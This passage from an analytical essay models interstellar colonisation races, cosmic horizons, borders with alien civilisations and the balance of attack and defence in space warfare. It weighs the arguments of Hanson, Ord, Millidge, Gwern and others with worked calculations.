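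One researcher had thought Hanson was probably right, but later put the chance that an uncoordinated race would squander most of a galaxy at about 30 per cent. He pointed out that Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. He also thought one or two hops could reach every star in the galaxy, though travel between galaxies might need more. Still, he thought a very wasteful battle for each new system was plausible, and that neither side had a strong argument yet.

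*Space races* describes a potential loss beyond the resources spent on launching probes. As the universe cools, computing takes less energy, so a civilisation that waits could get far more computation from the same resources. Using them too early could reduce that computation by a factor of 10^30. A race that made owners use their resources early, for fear of losing them, could therefore be disastrous even if its probes consumed almost nothing.

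### A game of colonisation

A small game shows how rivals could burn a large share even though each of them would rather not. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Player A burns an amount cA of its half on colonisation, and player B burns cB. A ends up with

U = (0.5 − cA) + cA / (cA + cB)

The first part is what A keeps of the old galaxy, and the fraction is its share of the new one. Each extra unit A burns costs it one unit and increases its share at the rate cB / (cA + cB)². A therefore keeps spending until

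cB / (cA + cB)² = 1

The players are in the same position, so both burn the same amount, c. The condition becomes 1/(4c) = 1, which gives c = 0.25. Each burns half of what it owned, so together they burn half of the first galaxy, or a quarter of the two galaxies combined. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had burned nothing and split the new galaxy evenly, each would have had one full galaxy. But if neither burns anything, either one can take the whole new galaxy by burning a tiny amount.

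The total burned rises with the number of players. If n players start with equal shares of the first galaxy, each burns (n − 1)/n² of it, for a total of (n − 1)/n. Ten players burn 90 per cent of the first galaxy, or 45 per cent of the two galaxies combined.

A larger prize increases spending only until the players have nothing left to spend. If two players start with one galaxy between them and compete for V new ones, they burn a total of V/2 galaxies for V up to 2. At V = 2, they burn everything they own, which is a third of all the galaxies. For larger prizes, the share lost falls because they have nothing more to burn. In a contest for 999 galaxies, they still burn one galaxy, but that is only a thousandth of the total.

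If the same players have to win those 999 galaxies one at a time, they burn half a galaxy in every round and replace it from what they have won. By the end, they have burned 499.5 of the 1,000 galaxies. This makes t 50 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for one long jump with the same rule for dividing each prize. The toll therefore depends heavily on the range of probes and the speed of conversion.

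The rule itself may be wrong. It treats spending like lottery tickets, so a player who supplies two thirds of the spending gets two thirds of the prize. We can make the contest more or less sensitive to spending by changing A's share to

cA^r / (cA^r + cB^r)

Two equal players with enough resources would together use up r/2 of the prize. The lottery rule is the case r = 1. If extra spending hardly affects who wins, r might be 0.01, and the players would use up only half a per cent of the prize. People who expect a race to consume little are in effect assuming that r is close to zero once probes reach nearly the speed of light. Nobody has a good estimate of r, and it could be much higher if additional ships and warships keep improving a side's chances.

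When no free galaxy remains, V is zero and both players stop spending. They have nothing else to spend on because the game doesn't let either player attack what the other has kept. *Space races* also assumes that nobody can take claimed resources. Both the game and the paper therefore leave out the arming and fighting that could continue after the frontier closes.

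## When does the frontier close, and how long can rivals still reach each other?

Arming and fighting can continue after the race ends only while owners can still reach one another. That time is limited for distant owners because the expansion of the universe will eventually cut off every group of galaxies from the rest. Most of the dates below come from Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), which assumes that the standard model of cosmology is right. Busha, Adams and colleagues simulated the same future in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe* (2003) and found a similar cut-off date.

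Settling one galaxy takes very little time by comparison. A wave moving at a third of the speed of light, as in the earlier example from Hanson's model, would cross the Milky Way in about 300,000 years.

| Event | Time from now, or from launch | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way full | 300,000 years to a few million | Hanson's model; Wiblin |
| Probes have reached half of the galaxies they can ever reach | 30 billion years | Ord |
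| Probes have reached 90% | 60 billion years | Ord |
| Probes have reached 99% | 100 billion years | Ord |
| Our own group of galaxies loses contact with all others | 150 to 160 billion years | Ord; Busha and colleagues |
| Ordinary star formation ends | 1 to 100 trillion years | Ord |

The probe dates hold for any constant speed above about 2 per cent of the speed of light. Slower probes can reach fewer galaxies, but they take about as long to get to most of the ones they can reach. On these figures, the Milky Way is already full for more than 99.99 per cent of the time before the cut-off.

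### Why expansion ends contact

Dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space, is making the universe expand faster and faster. In the standard model its density never changes, and the distances between galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together will eventually double every 12 billion years. Imagine today's galaxies as points on a map that keeps stretching. In each 12-billion-year period, light crosses half as much of the map as it did in the period before. If it covers 8.6 billion light years of the map in the first period, it covers 4.3 billion in the second and about 2.2 billion in the third, and the total never exceeds about 17 billion. In general,

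reach = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future

where a(t) is the scale of the map compared with today's. The doubling hasn't quite settled into its final rhythm yet, and Ord calculates a reach of 16.5 billion light years. Cosmologists call this limit the event horizon. Nothing that leaves Earth today can ever get to a galaxy beyond it.

About 20 billion galaxies lie inside the horizon, and about three leave it each year. A civilisation that waited 50 million years before setting out would lose 1 per cent of them, and one that waited a billion years would lose about 20 per cent. A civilisation without rivals could spend millions of years improving its probes and lose almost none of these galaxies. So if racers leave as early as they can, nearly all of their haste is due to competition.

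The horizon also limits how far a power can supervise its own colonies. A ship that travels more than 8.2 billion light years, half the distance to the horizon, can never return or report home. Seven eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that distance, where founders cannot hold colonists accountable.

Owners who are far apart lose contact first. Solving Ord's equations for different distances shows that two galaxies now 10 billion light years apart can exchange signals only if they send them within about 8 billion years. For galaxies 1 billion light years apart, the deadline is about 48 billion years from now, and each further tenfold reduction in distance adds another 40 billion. Slower craft have earlier deadlines. A craft travelling at 2 per cent of the speed of light could not reach another group if it left ours after about 80 billion years.

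These deadlines apply to sending, and arrivals can come much later. A signal sent a billion years before the deadline would take about 50 billion years to arrive. An owner might therefore have to keep watch long after its neighbours could no longer send anything new that would reach it.

Ord calls the time before the cut-off the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. A war or a harmful ideology can spread from group to group until the era of isolation begins, after which a disaster in one group can't affect the others. Since computing takes less energy in a colder universe, owners may want to save most of their resources for the era of isolation, though hardware may not work at such low temperatures. A patient owner would therefore have a very large stock to guard while distant rivals could still reach it.

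### Where expansion never separates rivals

Gravity holds some galaxies together in bound groups, and these stay together while the space between groups expands. Ord compares two such galaxies to weights on a stretching rubber sheet, joined by a spring strong enough to keep them at the same distance. Busha and colleagues give a rough test. A body that is now moving with the general expansion, at a distance of r million parsecs from a mass M, will stay bound to it if

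M > 3 × r³ trillion solar masses

The Virgo cluster is about 16 million parsecs away, so it would need over 12,000 trillion solar masses to keep the Milky Way bound to it by gravity. It has only 50 to 100 trillion, so cosmic expansion will carry it out of our reach.

We won't lose our nearest neighbours, because the Milky Way, Andromeda and about 50 smaller galaxies are gravitationally bound in the Local Group. Nagamine and Loeb, in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, simulated the group's future and found that the two large galaxies merge, leaving one massive galaxy inside our horizon. Ord expects the smaller ones to have joined it by about 450 billion years from now. Rivals in the Local Group will therefore get closer together. Busha and colleagues find that expansion has essentially no effect inside a galaxy. They also find that the longest-lived stars burn for about 17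 trillion years, roughly a hundred times as long as galaxy groups take to lose contact with each other.

Isolation therefore removes all foreign threats only if every bound group has a single owner. If several owners share a group, their rivalry can last as long as there is anything to fight over. Large clusters are more likely to be shared because they contain many galaxies (Virgo has about 1,000). Rivals racing to expand may even end up sharing a single galaxy if they aim probes at individual stars.

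### If dark energy changes

All of these dates depend on dark energy staying constant, and cosmologists are less sure of that than they were when Ord wrote. Galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona have provided evidence that dark energy varies over time. According to *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025), the preference for varying dark energy is between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which other datasets analysts include, which is below the five that physicists usually require to claim a discovery.

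Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. In one model they tested, the data gave a 93.8 per cent preference for a future change in dark energy that might make the universe collapse. Wang and Mota (2025), in *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?*, reply that DESI's claim isn't robust, although their own analysis suggests that matter will eventually dominate. A more radical claim from November 2025 held that the expansion is already slowing. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reports that a study led by Phil Wiseman of the University of Southampton attributes this result to a misunderstanding. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, still describes a collapse as a remote possibility. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií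 na jedné mapě*, the analysis of DESI's full five-year survey is expected in 2027.

A modest change in the acceleration would make little difference. Ord explains that as long as the expansion keeps accelerating, and no faster than in the standard model, a civilisation can reach only a finite number of galaxies and galaxy groups still lose contact. If the acceleration stopped for good, the horizon would disappear. Rivals could then reach each other indefinitely, and only other civilisations would limit the frontier. A collapse would bring separated groups back together. An owner who expects isolation to end its need for defence is therefore relying on a property of dark energy that nobody has yet established.

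### A frontier that closes in one place at a time

Thirty billion years after the first launch, probes have reached only half of the reachable galaxies, but the Milky Way has been full for nearly all of that time. If the leading probes fly at close to the speed of light, a later launch from the Milky Way will never catch them, so its owners can't rejoin the race at the edge. They may still be spending resources on defence.

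The one-time loss and the ongoing loss therefore overlap in time, even though each place suffers the one-time loss first. Galaxies near the edge are also settled later, so they spend less time exposed to foreign powers. Suppose defence uses up 1 per cent of an owner's remaining stock every 10 billion years until the groups lose contact, 150 billion years from now. A galaxy settled at the start would lose about 14 per cent of its stock, while one settled 60 billion years later would lose about 9 per cent, because it needs defending for only 90 billion years.

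### Borders with other civilisations

Other civilisations may already have taken part of the frontier by the time Earth's descendants reach it. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, the 2021 paper Hanson co-wrote, models "grabby" civilisations, which all spread at the same speed, visibly change the space they take, and last unless another grabby civilisation displaces them.

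The argument for the model starts with the puzzle of why humans seem to have appeared so early. Advanced life may require several very unlikely evolutionary steps. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T grows as Tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Some stars will last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so most advanced life ought to appear long after us. Hanson and his co-authors explain our early arrival by arguing that if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that evolves in unoccupied space, as ours did, has to do so before then.

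They estimate n from the history of life on Earth, and how often grabby civilisations arise by treating our own date as a typical one for their origin. They infer the expansion speed from the fact that we see none of these civilisations. Slow expanders would show up as large patches in our sky, whereas fast ones arrive soon after their light does. On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

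If that is right, the frontier closes far sooner than the event horizon would close it. Even a territory of 30 million galaxies contains less than 0.2 per cent of the 20 billion that Ord counts as within our reach. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* compares such territories to the bubbles that form and grow during a phase change such as boiling. When two territories meet, the border runs through the points both sides would reach at the same time. The grabby model does not cover what happens next, beyond the remark that the two sides "might fight over volumes, or maintain peaceful borders".

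Most of each territory would be well behind its border. In a spherical territory with evenly spaced galaxies, the outermost layer, one galaxy deep, contains about 10 per cent of the galaxies if there are 100,000 of them, and under 2 per cent if there are 30 million. If only these galaxies needed defences against rivals, defence would use a small share of the territory's resources. Whether the galaxies further in would also need defences depends on how far into a territory an attack can reach.

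There may be little time to prepare for a meeting. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a civilisation that starts a billion light years away and spreads at half the speed of light becomes visible a billion years before it arrives. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about 10 million years. Ord notes that a civilisation could also hide by delaying all visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer get ahead of the civilisation's own spread, so others would see nothing until it reached them. A cautious power might therefore start arming before it had any evidence of neighbours.

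*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects to the model on the grounds that machines might spread without harvesting energy on a galactic scale, which would make the absence of a visible frontier weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and his co-authors allow that expansion might change a region's appearance only subtly, in which case their estimate of its speed would fall. The timing puzzle largely goes away if very few hard steps were needed and planets around long-lived stars can't support advanced life, though Hanson and his co-authors consider such strict limits implausible. The estimate of how common grabby civilisations are rests on a single date, our own. The model gives a good reason to take foreign borders seriously, but its figure of 2 billion years shouldn't carry much weight.

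Borders with other civilisations would also reopen problems that a civilisation had solved at home. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from pushing the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. He credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the same challenges will return whenever civilisations from different planets meet, but leaves it aside to limit the paper's scope.

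Of the three safeguards, an advantage for defenders may be the only one already in place when Earth's descendants first meet another civilization. It depends on physics, so it would hold at every border without anyone's agreement. A government that keeps the peace among Earth's descendants has no authority over strangers, and coordination would have to start again with people who share no history or institutions with them.

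### A race to gather matter

Claiming territory might not even end the competition for stars, because some owners may want to move them. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, considers a Kardashev III civilisation, one that can use the energy output of a whole galaxy. To keep distant stars from slipping over the horizon, it would surround each one with collectors and use the star's own energy to drive it towards home. A star of mass M and luminosity L would reach a speed of

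v = √(2ηLΔt / M)

after a time Δt, where η is the share of its output that goes into motion. With perfect efficiency, the Sun would reach 1.2 per cent of the speed of light in a billion years. Reflecting its light in one direction would give it less than a hundredth of that speed, so the civilisation would have to throw off some of the star's mass, or another star's, as propellant.

Very light stars accelerate too slowly to escape the expansion, and heavy ones burn out on the way. The best stars to collect have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. Hooper estimates that a civilisation could collect stars from about 210 million light years away if they travel at up to a tenth of the speed of light. Thirty billion years from now, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would without them.

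That figure assumes perfect efficiency. Hooper's formula also covers only the acceleration, but the stars would have to slow down again at the end. By Ord's figures, anything moving faster than about 0.2 per cent of the speed of light at Earth's position escapes the Milky Way.

It is also unclear how many owners would want to do this. Ord notes that stars release less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. An owner who could capture that energy would have little reason to haul stars for their light. A civilisation that wanted the most total computation would do best to spread out and use matter where it lies. Gathering makes sense mainly for a project that needs a great deal of matter in one place. An owner with such a project could move to a large cluster instead, which would make clusters especially valuable targets in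 the original race.

Those who did want to gather matter could collect as many as about 2 billion galaxies by Ord's upper bound, which is the number within half the distance to the horizon, before subtracting what the hauling would use up. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) gives a stricter limit of 1/64 of the energy now within the horizon.

A lone civilisation might haul stars too, but rivalry could add a lot of waste. Two powers can't both collect the same star, so each would have a reason to start first. The Virgo cluster is well within Hooper's range, and its owners might refuse to give up their stars.

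A larger collection of stars gives one bound group an advantage over another only until they lose contact. But within the Local Group, an owner who brought in thousands of galaxies' worth of stars would be stronger than neighbours who could never get away. Those neighbours would have good reason to haul in stars too, even if every star in the Local Group had belonged to somebody for billions of years.

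## Can settled territory be taken by force?

Instead of hauling in their own stars, those neighbours could try to seize or destroy each other's. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, analyses such a war between Andromeda and the Milky Way, each controlled by a single Kardashev III civilisation. He assumes that the two civilisations have roughly equal resources, have invented everything worth inventing and are bound by known physics. The galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, which is close for separate galaxies and helps the attacker.

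Millidge concludes that the attacker would use far more resources than the defender, and more than it could hope to gain. He says he isn't a physicist, and some of his figures are wrong by large factors, though most of these errors matter less than their size suggests.

### Lasers

An attacker can strike fastest with light, by surrounding its stars with collectors and turning their output into laser beams. The beams lose almost nothing on the way because the space between galaxies is nearly empty. Nothing travels faster than light, so the defender cannot detect a beam before it hits.

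Millidge imagines 10^35 watts, the output of about 260 million Suns, landing on a spot a few hundred kilometres across. He says this would vaporise the Earth in 10 microseconds, and Wiblin says a few microseconds. Tearing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2.2 × 10^32 joules, so it would actually take about 2 milliseconds. That is 200 times Millidge's figure, but still too short for any defender to respond. Even the output of a single Sun would tear the Earth apart in about a week.

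A bigger error concerns focus. Every beam spreads as it travels, and the width of the spot it makes is roughly

s ≈ 1.22 × λ × L / D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the laser array. To put green light on a spot 300 kilometres wide at Andromeda's distance, D has to be about 48 million kilometres, a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge says thousands of kilometres would do. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned review of his essay, catches the mistake but overshoots, with an array over a thousand times wider than the formula requires.

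This correction also favours the defender, since the attacker has to build on a much larger scale. But a planet would still be vulnerable, because a civilisation that surrounds stars with collectors already builds structures that large, and the array can consist of many small lasers with gaps between them. Even a poorly focused beam would be deadly. An array 5,000 kilometres wide would produce a spot about twice as wide as the Sun, but at 10^35 watts the Earth would still absorb enough energy to destroy it in about two minutes.

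Another objection in the review is that lasers scattered across a galaxy can't coordinate during a battle, because signals between them take thousands of years. That delay would stop them from reacting together to news, but not from carrying out a first strike on a timetable agreed long before, with a separate array at each star.

The attacker's real difficulty is knowing where to aim. Light from the Milky Way takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the beam takes as long to come back, so it arrives where the target should be according to information 5 million years old. Stars move predictably enough for that. A habitat with an engine doesn't. If it changes its speed by u just after the attacker's last view of it, then by the time the beam arrives it could be anywhere within a distance of

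r = u × 2L / c

from where the attacker expected it. To be sure of a kill, the attacker has to sweep a circle of that radius. Suppose that u is 100 metres per second and that killing the habitat takes 10 billion joules per square metre, enough to boil away about 15 centimetres of iron. The table ignores the pull of nearby stars. An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

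| Distance | Age of information | Radius to sweep | Energy per habitat | Time at 10^35 watts | Time with one Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 1.7 light years | 8 × 10^42 joules | 2.5 years | 650 million years |
| 10,000 light years | 20,000 years | 420 AU | 1 × 10^38 joules | 21 minutes | 10,000 years |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 4 AU | 1 × 10^34 joules | 0.1 seconds | 1 year |

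An attacker in Andromeda would need the mass-energy of about 15 Earths to kill one habitat, which is probably more than the habitat is worth to anybody. The energy needed grows with the square of the distance, so a rival 100 light years away could do it with the mass-energy of an asteroid about 50 kilometres wide.

An attacker who owns a galaxy and can turn matter into energy efficiently could fire blindly into the places where habitats might be without exhausting its energy, although Millidge says otherwise. A beam passes through the whole depth of a galaxy, so the attacker has to sweep at most the galaxy's face. Covering a disc 100,000 light years wide at the same dose would take about 7 × 10^51 joules. This is the mass-energy of 40,000 Suns, a tiny fraction of the energy available to such an attacker.

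At 10^35 watts the sweep would take over 2 billion years, and each habitat could expect one hit in that period, so the defender would have time to replace what it lost. It could also thicken its shields: a hundred metres of ice would lengthen the sweep to about 60 billion years. The defender has to shield only its habitats, while the attacker has to supply enough energy to sweep the whole disc. Lasers from another galaxy could go on killing people indefinitely, but they couldn't clear the territory for an invader.

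A natural alternative to the laser is the jet of matter and radiation that some giant black holes emit. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) calculates that a jet one degree wide would be about 44,000 light years across by the time it reached the Milky Way from Andromeda. If it were as powerful as the jet in the galaxy M87, it would heat its targets about a twenty-millionth as much as sunlight heats the Earth. Turning the black hole to redirect the jet would take at least millions of years.

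### Relativistic kill vehicles

The attacker can hit a moving target with a relativistic kill vehicle, a steerable projectile that destroys its target by impact at a large fraction of the speed of light. It needs no warhead because, by the figures in *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, each kilogram at 0.9c carries the energy of 28 megatons of TNT. It can look for targets with its own sensors and adjust its course as it approaches, so unlike a laser, it doesn't depend on old information.

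The price of steering is warning. Light from the launch gets there first, and the projectile follows after

warning = (L / c) × (c / v − 1)

An attack from Andromeda at 0.9c would give the defender about 278,000 years of warning. Millidge and Wiblin both give 250,000, so this correction adds about a tenth to the warning time. The attacker's speed matters much more. At 0.99c, the warning falls to 25,000 years, but the attacker needs 4.7 times as much energy per kilogram as at 0.9c. At 0.999c, it falls to 2,500 years.

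These figures are maximums that assume the defender sees the launch. Millidge expects an attacker to hide launches among its ordinary industry and to keep the projectiles cold and dark. The projectiles become easier to detect as they approach, because they move far faster than natural objects and light up when they hit dust, which the defender could spread in their path. Detection matters a great deal, since a defender can't deflect a projectile it hasn't seen. Millidge thinks detection favours the defender but doesn't claim to be certain.

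A defender has little time to stop a projectile moving near light speed, because the light that reveals it arrives only shortly before it does. The review of Millidge's essay considers a projectile at 0.9c that the defender spots one light-hour away, and allows 4,000 seconds to deal with it. The projectile takes 4,000 seconds to cover that distance, but its light takes 3,600 seconds to reach the defender, which leaves 400 seconds to respond. A laser fired immediately would meet the projectile only 210 seconds before impact. The defender therefore needs sentries far out, with lasers of their own.

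Once the defender has found the projectile, it needs far less energy than the attacker, because it doesn't have to stop the projectile. Space is so empty that a projectile pushed slightly off course, with its sensors blinded or its engine broken, will almost certainly hit nothing. The review questions whether deflection takes little energy, estimating that shifting a billion-kilogram projectile 100 kilometres off course in 4,000 seconds, which means changing its sideways speed by 25 metres per second, would take about 10^20 joules. But the attacker used at least 10^26 joules to launch it, a million times as much. If the defender has only 210 seconds, the change in sideways speed must be 19 times as large, and the attacker has still used about 60,000 times as much energy.

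An attacker would do better to strain the defender's targeting than its energy supply. Millidge expects projectiles to break up near their targets. A billion-kilogram projectile could become a billion one-kilogram pieces, each as destructive as a very large nuclear bomb. He thinks a single laser installation might handle a thousand targets a second. The defender would need almost 5,000 installations within range to handle all the pieces in 210 seconds, but only one if the projectile broke up a year out.

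The best attack in Millidge's account combines the two weapons, with beams destroying the fixed defences just as the projectiles arrive. This loses some of the beam's surprise. If the projectiles fly at 0.99c, light from their launch reaches the defender 25,000 years before either weapon does, and a defender who notices it can scatter everything that can move.

### Invasion fleets

Lasers and projectiles can destroy a neighbour's territory, but taking it requires ships to slow down and land. Ships that brake with rockets must carry all their fuel with them and fire their exhaust towards the defenders, perhaps for thousands of years, which makes surprise difficult. They then face an entrenched population with its industry intact, millions of light years from help. Millidge therefore sees invasion as the last stage of a war, after bombardment has wrecked the defender's sensors.

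The review points out that ships can brake without fuel by using magnetic or reflecting sails. This doesn't help an attacker hide, because a sail dragging through thin gas glows. Making the ship small does more to hide it. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator needs an antimatter rocket with a starting mass of only about 3 kilograms to stop from 0.99c. If the rocket braked over a thousand years, its total output would average about 8 megawatts, roughly as much as a large wind turbine. It would be an exaggeration to call this a beacon, Millidge's term for a braking fleet.

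A replicator that small would still have to grow for a long time where all the matter has an owner. If it survived long enough to build lasers, it would be fighting at a range of hundreds or thousands of light years, and the defender would lose most of the protection that distance provides. To be secure, an owner therefore has to detect tiny thefts of matter anywhere in its galaxy. Millidge thinks this is fairly easy in peacetime.

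### From failed conquest to little waste

Millidge infers that whoever fills a galaxy first will keep it, except for short early wars where two colonisers arrive at about the same time. Wiblin goes further and concludes that few resources would go to waste afterwards.

The claim that conquest fails is not enough to support Wiblin's step. An attacker who overestimates its own strength can start a ruinous war that it has no chance of winning, and conquest isn't the only reason to attack. The calculations above also don't show that defence uses few resources in total, because they only compare a shot with the means of stopping it. They leave out the upkeep of sentries and lasers that may wait a billion years for a target, and the resources needed to scatter everything into mobile habitats.

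In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, a podcast interview, Sandberg gives an example of another motive for attack. A civilisation that cared only about reducing suffering might want to take resources from a neighbour whose way of life caused a lot of it. Millidge accepts that an attacker with such a motive could keep up a siege more or less forever, though he thinks it would take a small but noticeable share of the attacker's energy budget. A beam of 10^35 watts would use the mass-energy of about 18,000 Suns in a billion years, which could be a tiny share of the attacker's whole stock. Wiblin responds that negotiation would be appealing, and that everyone in view would see the war and might intervene.

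### Unprepared and unequal owners

Everything so far assumes that the defender has prepared. Building industry around stars is more efficient when there is nobody to fear, but Millidge thinks a young civilisation that had built all its industry there could lose most of it in the first strike.

An attack may also arrive before the owner has finished preparing. A neighbour in Andromeda could see the first collectors around our stars and have a beam here within 5 million years of their construction. Dismantling a star with only starlight for power would take much longer. People and vital stores could move sooner, but for a while most of the fuel would stay where an enemy could predict. That period is short compared with the settled phase, so it adds more to the one-time losses than to the losses that continue permanently.

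Millidge takes some comfort from the Earth's survival. A civilisation in a nearby galaxy could have detected life here for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has destroyed it. This is weak evidence, because we would not be here to consider it if someone had.

The review's broadest objection is that Millidge's result follows from his assumption that the two sides are equal. A defensive advantage of 60,000 to one is enough against an equal, but perhaps not against a much bigger neighbour. In Hanson and his co-authors' model of grabby civilisations, each civilisation eventually holds at least 100,000 galaxies. If one of them concentrated its strength on an isolated galaxy, it could lose almost every exchange and still win. Distance would still limit it, since most of its galaxies would be much farther from the target than Andromeda is from us.

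New physics could change all of this, as Millidge says at the start. If wormholes existed and a probe could carry one end of one, an invader's supply line might be as short as the defender's. But the defender could also move forces through wormholes, so it isn't obvious who would gain. A weapon that destroyed everything, such as vacuum decay (a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at near light speed), would make the resources needed for conquest irrelevant.

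### Short distances

Millidge is much less confident in the defender's advantage inside a galaxy. He calls attack and defence "much more finely balanced" between neighbouring stars, or between factions that share the Milky Way, and gives the defender only a small edge. The table of sweeping energies shows how fast the protection disappears as distances shrink. The defender has even less protection within the Solar System. When a beam from Mars arrives, the information used to aim it is typically 25 minutes old, and in that time a course change of 100 metres per second moves a habitat only 150 kilometres. An array about 140 metres wide could focus the beam to a one-kilometre spot on the habitat.

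This makes it hard to apply the intergalactic result to Earth's descendants. Powers that all started on Earth would be neighbours first within the Solar System, then across interstellar distances, and only much later across the gap to Andromeda. Even that gap will eventually close, since the two galaxies are due to merge.

Sandberg reaches a similar view. He thinks war is unlikely on some scales but not on others. In Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are extremely dangerous. Further out, distance gives people time to move away. But better engines might then make each solar system easy to reach, and he finds it hard to imagine several hostile parties coexisting inside one. On the galactic scale he thinks the answer is unclear and depends partly on physics. On the largest scales he thinks defence wins easily, because the galaxies are moving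 apart and eventually even a message sent from one won't reach another.

Even the case of Earth orbit is disputed. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that the balance there is moving decisively towards defence, because operators now use constellations of thousands of satellites. This is a small-scale version of Millidge's remedy, which is to replace a few valuable targets with many cheap ones.

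### The argument for striking first

If planets and stars are so easy to hit, rivals might attack out of fear, even if they want nothing the other side has. The essayist Gwern argues in *Colder Wars* that pre-emptive strikes between star systems are almost certain. He starts from the early Cold War, when some Americans wanted to bomb the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces. A first strike was tempting because it could come from many directions at once, each hit would be devastating, no defence would work, and the victim would learn of it too late to respond. Gwern thinks these conditions hold even more strongly in space, where an attacker can throw asteroids or send fast projectiles from any direction.

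During the Cold War, the threat of retaliation kept the peace. Gwern accepts that star systems could use the same threat, for example by hiding fleets in deep space that would retaliate if signals from home stopped. But the threat works only if the victim knows whom to blame. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb to its makers by its fallout. But if an attacker secretly enters the outskirts of another system and pushes an icy body from there towards the system's planets, the wreckage shows only that the object was local. An attacker could also use a rock stolen from a third party, so that the victim blames the third party.

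Gwern also considers the defender's advantages. A planet can bury its weapons and use its oceans to absorb waste heat, and he accepts that a network of telescopes with a massive laser would beat any halfway plausible fleet of ships. He is less sure about asteroids, because an attacker can dig lasers into those too, and an asteroid only has to survive until it hits. He admits that it isn't clear which side has the advantage, and then assumes the worse case.

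Two of his examples imply very different energy requirements for an attack. His worst case is a moon moving at nearly the speed of light, but accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to 0.99c would take the Sun's entire output for about a million years. An attacker would need far less energy than that. A few thousand tonnes at 0.9c would hit with as much energy as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and accelerating that mass would take about a thousandth of a second of the Sun's output.

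His claim that nothing can stop such an object is weaker. He points out that shattering a billion tonnes of ice leaves the same mass on the same course. That is true of a last-minute defence, but a defender with a year's notice could change the projectile's sideways speed by 20 centimetres per second and make it miss the Earth. The disagreement with Millidge therefore depends again on how early a defender can detect the projectile.

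The better reply is that Gwern's targets all live on planets. A first strike makes sense if it removes the other side's ability to hit back, and it can't do that against a population in scattered, moving habitats. Anonymity is also mainly a problem at close range, because the victim can at least tell which direction a beam or projectile from another galaxy came from. Neither reply helps while the rivals still live on a few planets around one star, and a frightened power could attack sooner if it knows the other side will soon be safe. If Gwern is right about that period, pre-emptive war is a danger of the frontier phase that fades as the survivors spread out.

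### An 80 per cent chance

Carlsmith says he is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that space warfare is defence-dominant. If it isn't, he fears an arms race with locusts that nobody could negotiate away, because locusts would enjoy building the weapons. The commenter who replied to his talk with the 80 per cent estimate and the expected loss of 20 per cent is very probably Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher.

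The reasoning behind the 80 per cent is a short version of Millidge's. Whoever reaches resources first can protect them with a small fraction of what they hold, unless an attacker sends far more. The reply also includes a serious counterargument, that the most efficient structures may be too slow to dodge an attack, so an owner who wants to be safe would have to forgo building them.

Getting from 80 per cent to a 20 per cent loss takes two further assumptions. Write a for the share of value lost if defence dominates, and b for the share lost if it doesn't. Then

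expected loss = 0.8 × a + 0.2 × b

The expected loss is 20 per cent if a is zero and b is 100 per cent. But a can't be zero if owners have to give up resources for defence. If they give up 5 per cent, the expected loss rises to 24 per cent. The value of b could be below 100 per cent, because some owners might deter their rivals or escape notice even where attack has the advantage. With a at 5 per cent and b at 50 per cent, the expected loss is 14 per cent.

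The estimate also uses one probability for every distance, though Millidge and Sandberg both think that distance determines whether defence dominates. Someone could reasonably put the chance of defence dominance well above 80 per cent between distant galaxies but not far above 50 per cent between neighbouring stars. The lower figure would apply first to rivals from Earth, since they would reach nearby stars before distant galaxies.

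## What does it cost to stay safe when nobody attacks?

Holding territory takes some resources even where defence dominates, and both sides can use a lot of resources defending a border that stays in place for a billion years. If a galaxy is safe only because its owner has sentries, lasers and scattered habitats, the owner has to keep them for as long as anyone could attack. The standing defence cost is what an owner spends or forgoes in this way even when no attack comes. It adds to d, the share of resources lost in the settled phase.

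The optimists expect staying safe to require modest resources. Millidge thinks a well-prepared civilisation could survive even a long bombardment by diverting a fairly small fraction of its resources, and Wiblin calls the galaxy-wide sensor network "very affordable". Neither estimates the total resources needed.

### What an owner builds and gives up

The table lists what Millidge thinks a safe civilisation needs, and separates one-time uses of resources from those that continue for as long as the danger lasts.

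| Precaution | One-time cost | Recurring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moving habitats instead of fixed structures around stars and black holes | Taking stars apart, building habitats | Propellant for changing course, less efficient use of energy |
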